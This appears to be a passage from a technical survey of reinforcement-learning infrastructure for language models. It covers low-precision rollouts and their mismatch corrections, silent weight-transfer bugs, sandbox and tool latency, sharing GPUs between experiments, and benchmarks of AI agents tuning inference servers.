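w = min(π_learner / π_sampler, C)

The limit C is typically 2. Suppose the learner gives a token a probability of 7% but the sampler gives it only 2%. A weight of 3.5 would make the token count as if it appeared in 7% of samples instead of 2%. TIS clips the weight to 2, so the token counts as if it appeared in 4%. The correction is incomplete, but without a limit, a few tokens with huge ratios could dominate the update. The TIS weight corrects only for the difference between two engines running the same policy, so the update still needs the usual clipped ratio between the new and old policies.

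### 8-bit rollouts with a 16-bit learner

The simplest design quantizes only the sampler. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained in BF16 and, after every update, converted the linear layers to blockwise FP8 for sampling. They left the output layer in 16 bits because errors there directly affect the token probabilities.

The tests used H100s and allowed responses of up to 20,000 tokens. Low-precision generation was 10–20% faster for Qwen3-8B and 30–50% faster for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The latter is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The MoE model has more weights to fetch, and halving their size frees more memory for the cache.

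For the 8B model, quantizing only the cache made generation 38% faster, compared with about 20% for only the linear layers and 44% for both. With a 16-bit cache, the runs had often run out of memory and preempted rollouts. An 8-bit cache needs new scales after each update, because the keys and values change with the weights. Calculating the scales in the training engine took 2–3% of the step time. A team should check that its system recalculates the scales, because vLLM uses a scale of 1 if the checkpoint contains none, which *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) describes as coarse.

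With TIS, the 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed close to that of the 16-bit run, but it was noticeably lower without TIS. The MoE model matched the 16-bit run in one experiment. In another, the mismatch grew until about step 700, when the KL rose above 5 and both accuracy and response length fell sharply, even though TIS was on and the router was in 16 bits in both engines. Qiu and colleagues attribute the crash to small numerical differences that send the same token to different experts in the two engines.

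Some teams may not be able to run FP8 rollouts with an MoE model. Verma tried four ways of running them on the same GPUs as the trainer, using veRL and vLLM, and none worked. The available quantization settings did not fit the experts' dimensions or the memory budget.

### The same 8-bit format on both sides

If the learner rounds its numbers the same way as the sampler, many of the errors match and cancel out. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses one blockwise FP8 scheme for rollouts and for the learner's forward pass. The learner also keeps a 16-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost to rounding.

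Low-precision generation on H100s was 1.07 to 1.33 times as fast as BF16 generation, with the largest gain for a 32-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3-8B with rollouts of up to 8,000 tokens, generation was 1.10 times as fast, training was 1.41 times as fast, and the whole step was 1.16 times as fast. These figures are consistent if generation took about 76% of the BF16 step. Faster generation alone would then have made the step only 1.07 times as fast, so about half the gain came from faster training.

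With Xi and colleagues' method, the average benchmark score was 0.9 to 3.0 points below BF16 training in five of six comparisons and 2.0 points above it in the sixth. With FP8 only in the sampler, two of the six runs did not converge and the other four lost 2.9 to 10.3 points. In one test with 16,000-token rollouts, accuracy collapsed after 20 steps. Xi and colleagues don't give the total number of steps in their experimental setup, so it is unclear how long their method stayed stable.

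Their results for 8-bit sampling are much worse than those of Qiu and colleagues, even with similar models and shorter rollouts. One likely reason is that their baseline had no importance-sampling correction. They describe it as a simple conversion to FP8 and don't mention a correction.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used TIS in every run and found 8-bit training less stable than BF16 training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 500 steps. With FP8 rollouts and BF16 training, the model averaged 58.2% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.6% when both used BF16 and 54.1% when both used blockwise FP8. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate any damage late in the run.

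The cause was the probability ratio in the update, because dividing one slightly wrong probability by another made the relative error 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. A token in a bad rollout might have a true ratio of 0.83, but rounding could push it to 0.79, below the usual clipping limit of 0.8. The update then ignored the token instead of making it less likely. After about 100 steps, garbled responses began to spread because the updates no longer suppressed them. The fix was to recompute the ratios in BF16 every 20 steps and move the FP8 limits to clip the same fraction of tokens. The blockwise run then scored 58.6%.

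For the MoE model, however, Qiu and colleagues found FP8 in both the sampler and the trainer much safer than FP8 in the sampler alone. It reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as BF16, roughly 55–60%, and avoided the crash at step 700. Training did not get noticeably faster. The gradients needed E5M2, an 8-bit format with a wider range than E4M3. With E4M3 gradients, training collapsed after about 500 steps.

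Training can fail when the trainer and sampler both use 8 bits but in different formats. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) from SK Telecom describes a large MoE model whose trainer used MXFP8 while its sampler used blockwise FP8. The reward collapsed despite TIS. With blockwise FP8 on both sides, training was stable. The mismatch arose because the trainer defaulted to MXFP8 on Blackwell GPUs, while vLLM's mature 8-bit code for MoE models used the blockwise format.

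### MXFP8 on B200 GPUs

Zhang, who cites this collapse, tested in October 2026 how much a shared format helps. With Qwen3-8B fixed at its initial weights and an MXFP8 learner, the KL was 0.0081 with a BF16 sampler and 0.0068, or 16% lower, with an MXFP8 sampler. A more precise sampler is therefore a worse match for an 8-bit learner. The remaining mismatch probably comes from activations, which the two engines compute with different code. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the KL was 0.0090 with blockwise FP8 whose scales differed between sampler and learner, 0.0045 with MXFP8 on both sides, and 0.0018 with BF16 on both sides.

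The same MoE model, on four B200s with responses averaging about 6,500 tokens, gave these times per step:

| | BF16 | MXFP8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 133.6 s | 101.7 s | −23.8% |
| Weight update | 244.4 s | 221.3 s | −9.4% |
| Weight transfer | 3.5 s | 7.5 s | +4.0 s |
| Whole step | 506.0 s | 451.8 s | −10.7% |

A fixed cluster could therefore run 1.12 times as many of these experiments. Generation took only 26% of the BF16 step, partly because the optimizer ran on the CPU to save GPU memory. If generation took 72% of the step, as in one of the NVIDIA runs described earlier, the same 1.31× generation speedup alone would make the step 1.21 times as fast.

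Short sequences gave a different result. When Zhang trained Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, with average responses shrinking from about 1,250 to 600 tokens, MXFP8 made the step 5.1% slower. The slowdown came from the learner, which processes each batch in smaller pieces called *micro-batches*. MXFP8 added about 51.5 milliseconds per micro-batch and saved about 11.4 microseconds per token, which gives

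break-even = 51.5 ms / 11.4 µs ≈ 4,500 tokens per micro-batch

In the short task, the learner's micro-batches averaged about 3,400 tokens. With micro-batches of about 12,200 tokens in a longer task, the step was 6.4% faster than in BF16. In a separate test on identical data, MXFP8 updates took 15.4 seconds longer than BF16 updates with the smallest micro-batches and 7.6 seconds less with the largest. The GPU spent most of the added time idle, waiting for the CPU to send its next operation. On a machine with a slower CPU, 8-bit updates took 23% to 31% longer than BF16 ones. A team can therefore reduce the added time with larger micro-batches or a faster CPU.

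The break-even point does not measure sampler speed. With every linear layer in MXFP8, the 8B model generated rollouts only 2% faster than in BF16, which is less than the speed difference between two identically configured BF16 samplers. Only the MoE model showed the large generation gain.

Each configuration ran with one seed for at most 60 steps, and the MoE runs lasted only ten steps. The timings are still useful, but runs this short would not have shown any of the late collapses described above.

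### 4-bit rollouts

Training fails much sooner with a 4-bit sampler. *QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a 25-billion-parameter MoE model for 260 steps with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The run with NVFP4 rollouts and BF16 training collapsed after about 150 steps.

Most of the mismatch between the sampler and the learner came from the activations. The sampler receives an exact copy of the learner's weights, so the weights still match after rounding if both engines round them the same way. The activations already differ slightly before rounding. If one engine computes 2.49 and the other 2.51, E2M1 rounds the first to 2 and the second to 3. Rounding the learner's activations as well as the sampler's can therefore increase the mismatch.

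QUADS treats the two kinds of error separately:

1. The learner rounds its weights to NVFP4 in every forward pass but keeps its activations in BF16. The optimizer updates a 16-bit copy of the weights as if rounding had no effect.
2. The sampler measures the rounding error of its activations, selects the half of the channels with the largest errors, and adds a 4-bit correction to them. This takes less than 10% more arithmetic.

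| Setup | Average score on four mathematics and coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| BF16 on both sides | 73.15% |
| FP8 on both sides | 72.88% |
| NVFP4 rollouts, BF16 training | 51.37% |
| QUADS | 72.86% |

Plain NVFP4 generated tokens about 1.3 times as fast as FP8, and QUADS about 1.16 times as fast. If FP8 is itself 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as BF16, as it was for the MoE model in *FP8-RL*, QUADS would be about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as BF16. But Zhuge and colleagues didn't measure this directly, and the two studies used different hardware.

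A smaller test also suggests that 4-bit rollouts reduce accuracy more than 4-bit training does. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tests MXFP4, another 4-bit format, on a 3-billion-parameter model doing grade-school mathematics. Accuracy was 86.2% with 4-bit training and 16-bit rollouts, 73.3% with both in 4 bits, and 50.6% with 16-bit training and 4-bit rollouts. *TRACE* (2026) uses the sampler's rounded values to guide the learner's rounding, to address activations that fall on different sides of a rounding boundary in the two.

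A milder option is to use 4 bits only for the expert weights, which make up most of an MoE model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes RL rollouts with 4-bit expert weights, where the learner rounds its own weights to match. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a similar design with all activations in BF16. Using 4 bits only for the expert weights reduces the memory they need and the time to fetch them, but it does not use the GPU's fastest 4-bit arithmetic.

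### Weight transfers that fail silently

Every update requires a new quantized copy of the weights, and the sampler often rearranges that copy to suit its GPU code. Zhang ran into seven failures while building the MXFP8 system. Two stopped the program, but in the other five the job finished normally and reported success.

| Silent failure | Visible effect | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler quantized the output layer | Zero reward for all 20 steps | Layer audit, step monitor |
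| Sampler left some layers in 16 bits | None in the training metrics | Layer audit |
| SGLang combined new weights with old scales | Zero accuracy, KL of 7.2 | Test calculation, step monitor |
| vLLM used an old arrangement of the experts | KL of 0.047 | Test calculation |
| Logging settings hid a check's messages | The check printed nothing | A warning when a check cannot run |

A text-matching error caused the second failure. The settings excluded the router, named "mlp.gate", from quantization, but vLLM also excluded "mlp.gate_up_proj", which holds 52% of the linear weights in each layer of Qwen3-8B. The resulting KL of 0.007 to 0.010 was normal for an 8-bit system, so no KL-based alarm could have caught the error.

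The *layer audit* lists the weights that the running sampler holds in 8 bits and compares that list with the learner's. Checking only the configuration file would have missed the text-matching error. The *test calculation* runs a layer of each kind on random input after every transfer and compares the output with a reference computed from the new weights. Healthy layers differed from the reference by about 3–5% and the outdated experts by 174%; Zhang set the limit at 25%. The *step monitor* stops training if the probabilities are invalid, the KL exceeds 1, or nearly every response reaches the length limit in two consecutive steps.

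None of these checks confirms that the sampler's rounded weights match the learner's. To test this, Zhang compared about 600 MB of quantized weights from three layers byte by byte, at two points, and found no differences. A team can repeat this test whenever it changes its software. The routine checks and the quantization together took about 1% of the step time in the MoE runs, so there is little reason to skip the checks.

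### Choosing a precision for comparable experiments

If a new result must be directly comparable with earlier 16-bit runs, the safest choice is BF16 for both rollout generation and training, because the 1- to 3-point losses in *Jet-RL* are as large as many of the effects researchers look for. Better synchronous scheduling and speculative decoding can give similar or larger speedups without changing the policy that generates the rollouts, so it makes sense to try them first.

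A team that switches to lower precision needs to rerun its baseline. If it needs k reruns and each low-precision experiment is s times as fast, the switch saves GPU time only when the number of new experiments exceeds k / (s − 1). With three reruns and the 1.12× speedup of the MXFP8 study, the break-even point is 25 experiments. With a speedup of 1.28×, it is about 11. As with a change of schedule, the reruns should be full length, since the collapses came after as few as 20 steps and as many as 700. Repeating an earlier comparison between two recipes is also worthwhile, because the mismatch may affect a recipe that produces longer responses more and so change which one wins.

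For a dense model (one without separate experts), the best-supported option is a 16-bit learner with an 8-bit sampler and TIS. When memory limits the batch size, quantizing only the KV cache is a good first step. For an MoE model, it is safer to use the same 8-bit format for the learner and the sampler, with the router and output layer kept in 16 bits. Blockwise FP8 suits H100s and MXFP8 suits B200s. The evidence for full 4-bit rollouts is still too limited to justify comparing them with old runs, but they may suit a new series of experiments with its own baseline.

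Final evaluations should use 16 bits for every run. In the MXFP8 study, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 31.7% on grade-school mathematics with a BF16 sampler in vLLM and 33.6% with an MXFP8 one. In SGLang, the scores were 31.8% and 37.4%. An evaluation in the training precision could therefore show a gain before the model has learned anything.

The team should also compare whole learning curves. In Zhang's 60-step runs, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell by 49% with BF16 but only 4% with MXFP8. Final accuracy was nearly the same, but the two policies were at different stages of training, and their accuracy could have diverged in a longer run.

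## Idle GPUs: slow tools, sandboxes and sharing a cluster between experiments

Better batching, speculative decoding and low precision don't help a GPU that has no tokens to generate. When an agent runs a test suite or waits for a web page, its rollout pauses until the result arrives. When generation and training run on separate GPUs, the GPUs for one phase can be idle while the other phase runs. A system can generate other rollouts from the same experiment while it waits for a slow tool, and run work from a different experiment on GPUs that are waiting for the other phase.

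### Where an agent's step goes

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RollArt*, timed Qwen3-8B as it learned to fix real software bugs on 32 H800 GPUs. A step took 366 seconds on average, with 54% of that time spent on generation, 23% on training and 15% on starting the sandboxes. Doubling the speed of generation would make this step 1.37 times as fast, and even instant generation would make it only 2.2 times as fast.

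When some sandboxes failed to start in time, the average step took 513 seconds. This happened in about one in ten production steps. At that rate, failures would lengthen the average step by about 4%, so routine start-up adds more time than failures do. Starts are slow mainly because hundreds of containers download their software at once and then compete for the same disks and processors. Alibaba, which uses RollArt, added a cache between its servers and the store of container images, after which more than 99.99% of starts took less than a minute.

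Tools can also take up much of the step once the agent is running. In *JigsawRL*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that tools took 19.7% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter search agent, and they report that waiting can exceed half the total time when tools are slow.

### Generating other rollouts during a tool call

The simplest agent systems work in lockstep. Every agent produces an action, every tool runs, and the next turn begins when the slowest tool has finished. If one rollout needs 1 second for its first tool call and 9 for its second, while another needs 9 and then 1, both wait 18 seconds in lockstep. Each would wait only 10 if it could proceed without waiting for the other.

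RollArt runs each rollout independently. In a test with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn, this made steps 1.23 times as fast when the standard deviation of the delays was 1 second and 2.27 times as fast when the standard deviation was 10 seconds.

Independent rollouts keep the GPU busy only if there are enough of them. If each rollout spends a fraction w of its time waiting for tools, the system needs 1/(1 − w) times as many rollouts in progress to keep the same number generating, or about 1.67 times as many when w is 40%. The waiting rollouts' KV caches still take up memory, so when memory is already full, making the tools faster is the better option.

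Small delays in tool calls can noticeably slow rollout generation. In *ProRL Agent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding agent on eight H100s and replaced the usual terminal software in the sandbox with a direct connection to the shell. This cut the average command time from 0.78 to 0.42 seconds, which would save 18 seconds per rollout for an agent that runs 50 commands. GPU utilization rose from 68% to 78%, and throughput rose 28%, from 0.29 to 0.37 rollouts per second.

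ProRL Agent has separate groups of workers for starting sandboxes, running agents and scoring results. A worker that did all three would hold up new rollouts while it waited for a long test suite. With separate groups, one rollout's tests can run while another's sandbox starts, and a team can add workers to whichever group has the longest queue.

### How much the choice of sandbox matters

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four places to run an agent's commands: single containers, containers managed by Kubernetes cluster software, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines. Hosted sandboxes had the shortest start-up delay, but all of the authors work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes.

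For a minimal task, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included copying a code repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap between virtual machines and hosted sandboxes shrank to about 1.9×, because most of the time went on work that every option has to do.

A rollout of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds with the fastest option and 42.5 seconds with the slowest, excluding the model's generation and scoring. For a million such rollouts, Graviet and colleagues project 6,495 worker-hours with the fastest and 11,811 with the slowest, a 1.8× difference.

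These are hours of sandbox time, so the spread between them is weak evidence about GPU-hours. If other rollouts keep the GPUs busy, a slower sandbox only requires more sandbox workers. Even if a synchronous step had to wait for the full 19-second difference, that would be about 5% of RollArt's 366-second step. The study also used commands fixed in advance and avoided provider-specific tuning, so the gap could differ on a well-tuned cluster. A team should measure how long its GPUs wait for sandboxes before paying for faster ones.

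### Matching each kind of work to its hardware

RollArt also saves time by running each kind of work on suitable machines. Sandboxes run on ordinary servers without GPUs. Language-model scoring runs on an on-demand service, because GPUs reserved for it are mostly idle. In one run, four H800s set aside for a scoring model averaged 7.4% utilization. In a test on 16 H800s, moving the scoring model to the service freed four GPUs for generation and cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds. The comparison doesn't count the service's own GPUs, but including them should change the result little because the scoring work is small.

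Rollout generation can be split between two types of GPU. NVIDIA's H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H800 but 15% of its computing power, and costs about a third as much. In a game with many short turns, where prefill dominates, two H800s took as little as 53% of the time that six H20s took. In a mathematics task with long reasoning, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the time that the H800s took. Sending each task to the GPU type that suited it better made steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as using H800s alone for rollouts, at about the same cost.

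RollArt can also start more rollouts than a step needs and stop when enough have finished. Starting 36 groups of 12 instead of 32 groups of 8 made generation 1.62 times as fast, but required starting 69% more rollouts. Over-starting favours quick rollouts, as it does in RollPacker and APRIL.

With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, RollArt completed steps 2.05 times as fast as a synchronous baseline, 1.35 times as fast as a system that trains on the previous step's rollouts, and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL, a more fully asynchronous system. Training on the previous step's rollouts was 1.52 times as fast as the synchronous baseline, so over half of the 2.05× gain comes from asynchronous training. A team that already trains asynchronously can expect a speedup closer to 1.31×.

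Gao and colleagues built all three baselines in RollArt's own code, with the same independent rollouts and on-demand scoring. RollArt's remaining gain over them comes mostly from using two types of GPU and from tighter control of staleness, so a cluster with only one type of GPU would gain less. RollArt also ran on cheaper hardware, using 96 H800s and 32 H20s while the baselines used 128 H800s.

Alibaba also used RollArt for a week to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs, with only one failure. That is good evidence of reliability, but the run was not compared with a competing system. The reported 1.66× speedup came from changing the ratio of training to generating GPUs and tuning the reuse of cached text. Even with five generating GPUs for every training GPU, the trainer was idle for up to 62% of a step while waiting for rollouts.

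### Two experiments on one set of GPUs

Another experiment could use GPUs that are idle in this way. Suppose experiment A trains synchronously, with eight GPUs for rollouts and eight for training, and each phase takes 100 seconds. Each set of GPUs is then idle half the time. An identical experiment B can fill the gaps:

| Time | Rollout GPUs | Training GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 s | A, step 1 | idle |
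| 100–200 s | B, step 1 | A, step 1 |
| 200–300 s | A, step 2 | B, step 1 |
| 300–400 s | B, step 2 | A, step 2 |

After the first 100 seconds, all 16 GPUs are busy, and each experiment still completes a step every 200 seconds. Without sharing, B would need 16 GPUs of its own, so sharing doubles the number of experiments the same GPUs can run.

Rollouts usually take longer than training, which reduces the gain from sharing. If rollouts take 150 seconds and training takes 50, two experiments need 300 seconds of rollout time for each to complete a step. Each step therefore takes 300 seconds instead of 200, so each experiment runs 1.5 times as long, and the cluster's capacity rises to only 1.33 times its previous level.

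Giving each experiment its own rollout GPUs and sharing only the training GPUs works better here. Steps still take 200 seconds, and the two experiments need 24 GPUs instead of 32. This again raises capacity by 1.33×, but neither experiment slows down. Four such experiments could share the eight training GPUs and would need 40 GPUs instead of 64, a gain of 1.6×. These figures exclude the time to switch between models.

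Studies of sharing often report the fraction c of GPU-hours saved per experiment. A fixed cluster has the same GPU-hours as before and each experiment uses 1 − c times as many, so

capacity gain = 1 / (1 − c)

In the example with 24 GPUs instead of 32, c is 25% and the gain is 1.33×. That gain is an upper limit for the cluster because it assumes every experiment always has a suitable partner.

### Sharing only the training GPUs

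*PlexRL* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with pairs of mathematics experiments on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. The baseline was asynchronous training with separate, unshared GPUs for the two phases.

| Model | GPU-hours saved | Capacity gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.36% | 1.46× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.10% | 1.43× |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.58% | 1.60× |

Learning curves matched those of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown of individual jobs minimal but give no figure. As a rough estimate, the published parallelism settings imply 96 training GPUs and 32 rollout GPUs for each experiment with the largest model, or 256 GPUs for two. Sharing reduces this to 160, a saving of 37.5%. The measured saving is close to that, which implies almost no slowdown. The same calculation gives possible savings of 40% and 44% for the smaller models. The measured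 savings were lower, which would correspond to steps about 14% and 26% longer, although differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

The baseline had far too little rollout capacity for its training GPUs, which were idle for 71% to 81% of each cycle. With the largest model, giving a single experiment 64 rollout GPUs instead of 32 would save as much as sharing does if it halved generation time, which the long tail usually prevents. Sharing doesn't require generation to scale this way, but a team should rebalance its GPUs first and measure the benefit of sharing against that rebalanced setup.

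Each switch between experiments replaces one model's weights and optimizer state on the GPU with another's. Loading the optimizer state alone took 19 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter model. PlexRL keeps inactive models in the servers' ordinary memory, or on solid-state disks if that is full, and chooses the next request by its priority:

priority = 1 + waiting time / (running time + switching time)

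The switching time is zero if the right model is already loaded. Suppose two requests have each waited 60 seconds and need 40 seconds to run. The request whose model is loaded has a priority of 2.5, and the one that needs a 20-second switch has a priority of 2.0. The scheduler runs the first, which avoids a switch for now, and the other's priority keeps rising until it runs.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated three months of jobs from a real cluster. With sharing, the jobs finished in 56% of the time they took on isolated GPUs, equivalent to 1.8 times the capacity. This gain is larger than any of the measured ones, and its accuracy depends on how well the simulation represents switching and interference.

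### Sharing both sets of GPUs

Weave, first posted as RollMux, shares rollout GPUs as well as training GPUs. It is designed for synchronous experiments, which take turns in a fixed order. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 328 H20s for rollouts and 328 H800s for training.

Before adding an experiment to a group, Weave estimates how long the experiment's phases would take if every response reached the length limit. It rejects the placement if any member of the group would slow down by more than its owner allows. Since most responses are shorter than the limit, some of the reserved time is left over. Once about 80% of a batch's responses have finished, Weave moves the rest onto a few GPUs and starts the next experiment's rollouts on the others. This increased throughput by a factor of 1.06 to 1.28.

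Wu and colleagues replayed two weeks of production work, consisting of 200 jobs with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The GPUs cost $188,800 with Weave and $347,900 with separate, unshared GPUs, or 1.84 times as much. Running both phases of each job on the same H800s with veRL cost $262,800, which they calculate as 1.38 times the cost with Weave. The 1.38× figure is the more useful comparison because veRL was the cheaper of the two alternatives.

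This ratio compares costs, so it doesn't convert directly into experiments on a fixed cluster. At its peak, Weave used 152 H800s and 216 H20s, or 368 GPUs, while veRL used 328 H800s. Much of the saving over veRL therefore comes from cheaper GPUs, and there is no reason to expect a 1.38× gain in capacity on a cluster that has only H800s.

In smaller controlled tests, sharing lengthened the steps of individual jobs by 1.6% to 9.8%. Every job in the two-week replay stayed within its allowed slowdown, but the limits were loose, allowing some jobs up to twice the time they would take alone.

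### Running two experiments on the same GPU at once

When generation and training already alternate on the same GPUs, there are few completely idle periods for another experiment to fill. But decoding a few long rollouts barely uses the GPU's arithmetic units, which leaves computing power unused. JigsawRL runs one experiment's training on the same GPUs while another experiment finishes its last long rollouts, and controls how many of the GPU's processing units each may use.

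Pairing the right work is essential because decoding fewer than 128 rollouts hardly slowed down with a quarter of the processing units, whereas training and large-batch decoding took up to 2.7 times as long. JigsawRL plans the pairing from recent steps, since the number of active rollouts falls in much the same way during each step. It also moves the last rollouts onto fewer GPUs so that they don't slow the other experiment on every GPU.

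Hu and colleagues tested this on 4 to 64 GPUs, with two experiments at a time and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Total throughput averaged 1.56 times veRL's. They give the best result as 1.85 times in the abstract and 1.95 times in the evaluation. Each experiment's steps took 1.48 times as long on average and 1.14 times in the best case.

If two equal experiments share a cluster and each takes 1.48 times as long, the capacity gain is 2/1.48 = 1.35×, which is less than the average throughput gain. The two averages may cover different workloads, but 1.35× is the safer figure for planning. JigsawRL had 1.27 times the throughput of RollMux on average, though the two were about equal when rollouts and training took about the same time. That test ran on H100s, so RollMux could not benefit from cheaper rollout GPUs.

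### When sharing fails

The most obvious problem is that two experiments may need the same GPUs at the same time. When Wu and colleagues ran two rollout-heavy jobs on one rollout server, the jobs took 1.40 and 1.64 times as long as they would have alone. Together they still did 1/1.40 + 1/1.64 = 1.32 times as much work as one job would have done alone in the same time, so whether the slowdown is acceptable depends on how urgently the researchers need the results. The slowdown is worse when both jobs need the arithmetic units of the same GPU. In JigsawRL's tests, some compute-heavy phases took up to 2.19 times as long when paired, which is slower than running them one after the other.

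Memory limits how many experiments can share the same hardware. Weave needs about 240 to 520 GB of a server's main memory to keep one phase of one job ready, so a server with 1 to 2 TB can hold only two to five such phases. JigsawRL is also limited by GPU memory, because two training phases running at once on the same GPU can both run out.

Switching becomes too slow without enough ordinary memory. Wu and colleagues found that starting a phase took up to 135 seconds from disk, compared with 0.9 to 5.9 seconds from memory. With the 100-second phases in the example above, a 135-second start would last longer than the gap the phase was meant to fill.

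A cluster running only one experiment has no second job to fill the gaps, unless the team can split its work into independent runs. Asynchronous training also leaves less idle time to share, though some remains unless generation and training are well balanced. Wu and colleagues argue that fully asynchronous training leaves Weave nothing to reclaim, but the asynchronous jobs in PlexRL left their training GPUs mostly idle. JigsawRL still had 1.21 times the throughput of AReaL on average, because it also uses spare arithmetic capacity during decoding.

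Sharing a cluster can slow research even when the cluster finishes more experiments in total. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, and steps take 1.48 times as long, the whole series takes 1.48 times as long too. Sharing suits independent runs, such as several seeds of the same recipe.

When experiments share GPUs, each one's speed depends on the others, so a team comparing recipes should time them on unshared GPUs. In synchronous training, sharing affects only the timing, and Weave's reward curves stayed close to veRL's for 60 steps at three model sizes. In asynchronous training, sharing can also delay an update and so change how stale the next rollouts are.

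## How well AI systems optimize inference

Choosing batch sizes, training draft models and writing low-precision GPU code take a lot of expert time, and AI systems now do part of this work. Most of the evidence comes from serving customers rather than from RL. OpenAI reports that one of its models helped cut the company's serving costs by a fifth. In controlled tests, the best current models build serving systems that outperform standard engines, but in three of these tests, a third or more of the attempts failed to produce a valid server.

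### Savings in production

OpenAI's post *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its own serving system more efficient. The model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a language model edit files and run commands until it finishes a task.

The only stated cost saving is a 20% reduction in the cost of serving, which came mainly from improvements to *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the GPU. With this reduction, the same money buys 1.25 times as much output. GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote the production kernels, looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and made other kernel improvements. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages that the company maintains, and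 had built tools to check the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved the draft model for its own speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft's size, structure and features, then launched and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The model also helped engineers find uneven loads across servers and choose engine settings for each kind of workload, which they had previously chosen by rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. The post gives no figures for these last two improvements.

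Gains of this size on a production system are impressive, since its engineers had presumably already made the easy improvements. But OpenAI doesn't state the baseline, the hours its engineers spent directing and checking the work, or any effect on RL rollouts. The 15% gain may also be part of the 20% saving, so multiplying the two could count the same improvement twice.

In June 2026, the news site The Information reported a larger saving, with OpenAI's engineers cutting the cost of running its models by more than half. It also reported that at one point a couple of hundred GPUs were enough to serve ChatGPT's free and logged-out users. Industry sources attributed the saving to quantization, batching, reuse of KV caches and sending simple queries to smaller models. The last method has no equivalent in RL, because the policy has to generate its own rollouts. The report credited the engineers,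 so this figure is not evidence of what AI systems can do. The two accounts may also partly describe the same work.

### Agents against standard engines

Controlled tests fix the hardware, the time limit and the starting point, and let the agent work alone. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave each agent one H100, two hours, internet access and a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent had to deliver a working server for one of four goals: processing a long prompt quickly, generating a long output quickly, handling up to 64 requests at once, or balancing all three.

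The score is the speedup over a plain server written with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. A run that ends without a valid server scores 1×. The test covered 15 combinations of model and agent software, and the newest models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Method | Overall | Long prompt | Long output | Many requests | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated parameter search | 11.53× | 4.37× | 15.23× | 46.70× | 5.69× |
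| Random choice of parameters | 10.20× | 4.21× | 11.34× | 41.81× | 5.42× |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08× | 3.47× | 12.03× | 33.93× | 3.01× |
| vLLM with default settings | 4.05× | 1.25× | 2.25× | 48.69× | 1.96× |

The two search methods try combinations of vLLM's documented settings for the same two hours, without a language model. Even choosing settings at random beat the best agent overall.

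Handling many requests at once is the goal closest to rollout generation. On this goal, every agent did worse on average than vLLM or SGLang with default settings. Parameter search within vLLM didn't beat the defaults either. Only a search that could also switch engines did much better, reaching 89×. An agent's overall score can therefore be high even if it made throughput worse.

The agents knew the relevant techniques, since quantization came up in 96% of the runs and speculative decoding in 84%. But they tested very few of their ideas. In two hours, the median run launched the server with only one set of non-default vLLM settings. Agents reused the same settings in 81% of server restarts, so most restarts were recoveries from a crash rather than tests of new settings.

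Newer models with more time did much better. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ServerBench*, gave 11 models eight hours and no internet access to turn a minimal server into a complete one. The test replays recorded sessions of coding agents, in which many requests have to wait for the answers to earlier ones. The score is

value per dollar = price of all tokens in requests that met both latency targets / cost of the GPU time

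The two targets limit the time until the first token and the average time for each later token. If the qualifying tokens are worth $3.65 and the GPU time costs $0.83, the score is 4.40.

| Model served | Best standard engine | Best agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B on one L40 GPU | vLLM, 0.61 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.97 | 4.87× |
| Qwen3.5 9B on two L40s | SGLang, 1.62 | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.40 | 2.71× |
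| Qwen3.8 27B in 4 bits on two L40s | vLLM, 1.47 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2.64 | 1.80× |

Twenty-two of the 33 pairings of an agent with a model to serve produced a verified system, and 13 beat the best standard engine. Only Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat it in all three settings, and Astra's margin in the last setting was less than 1%.

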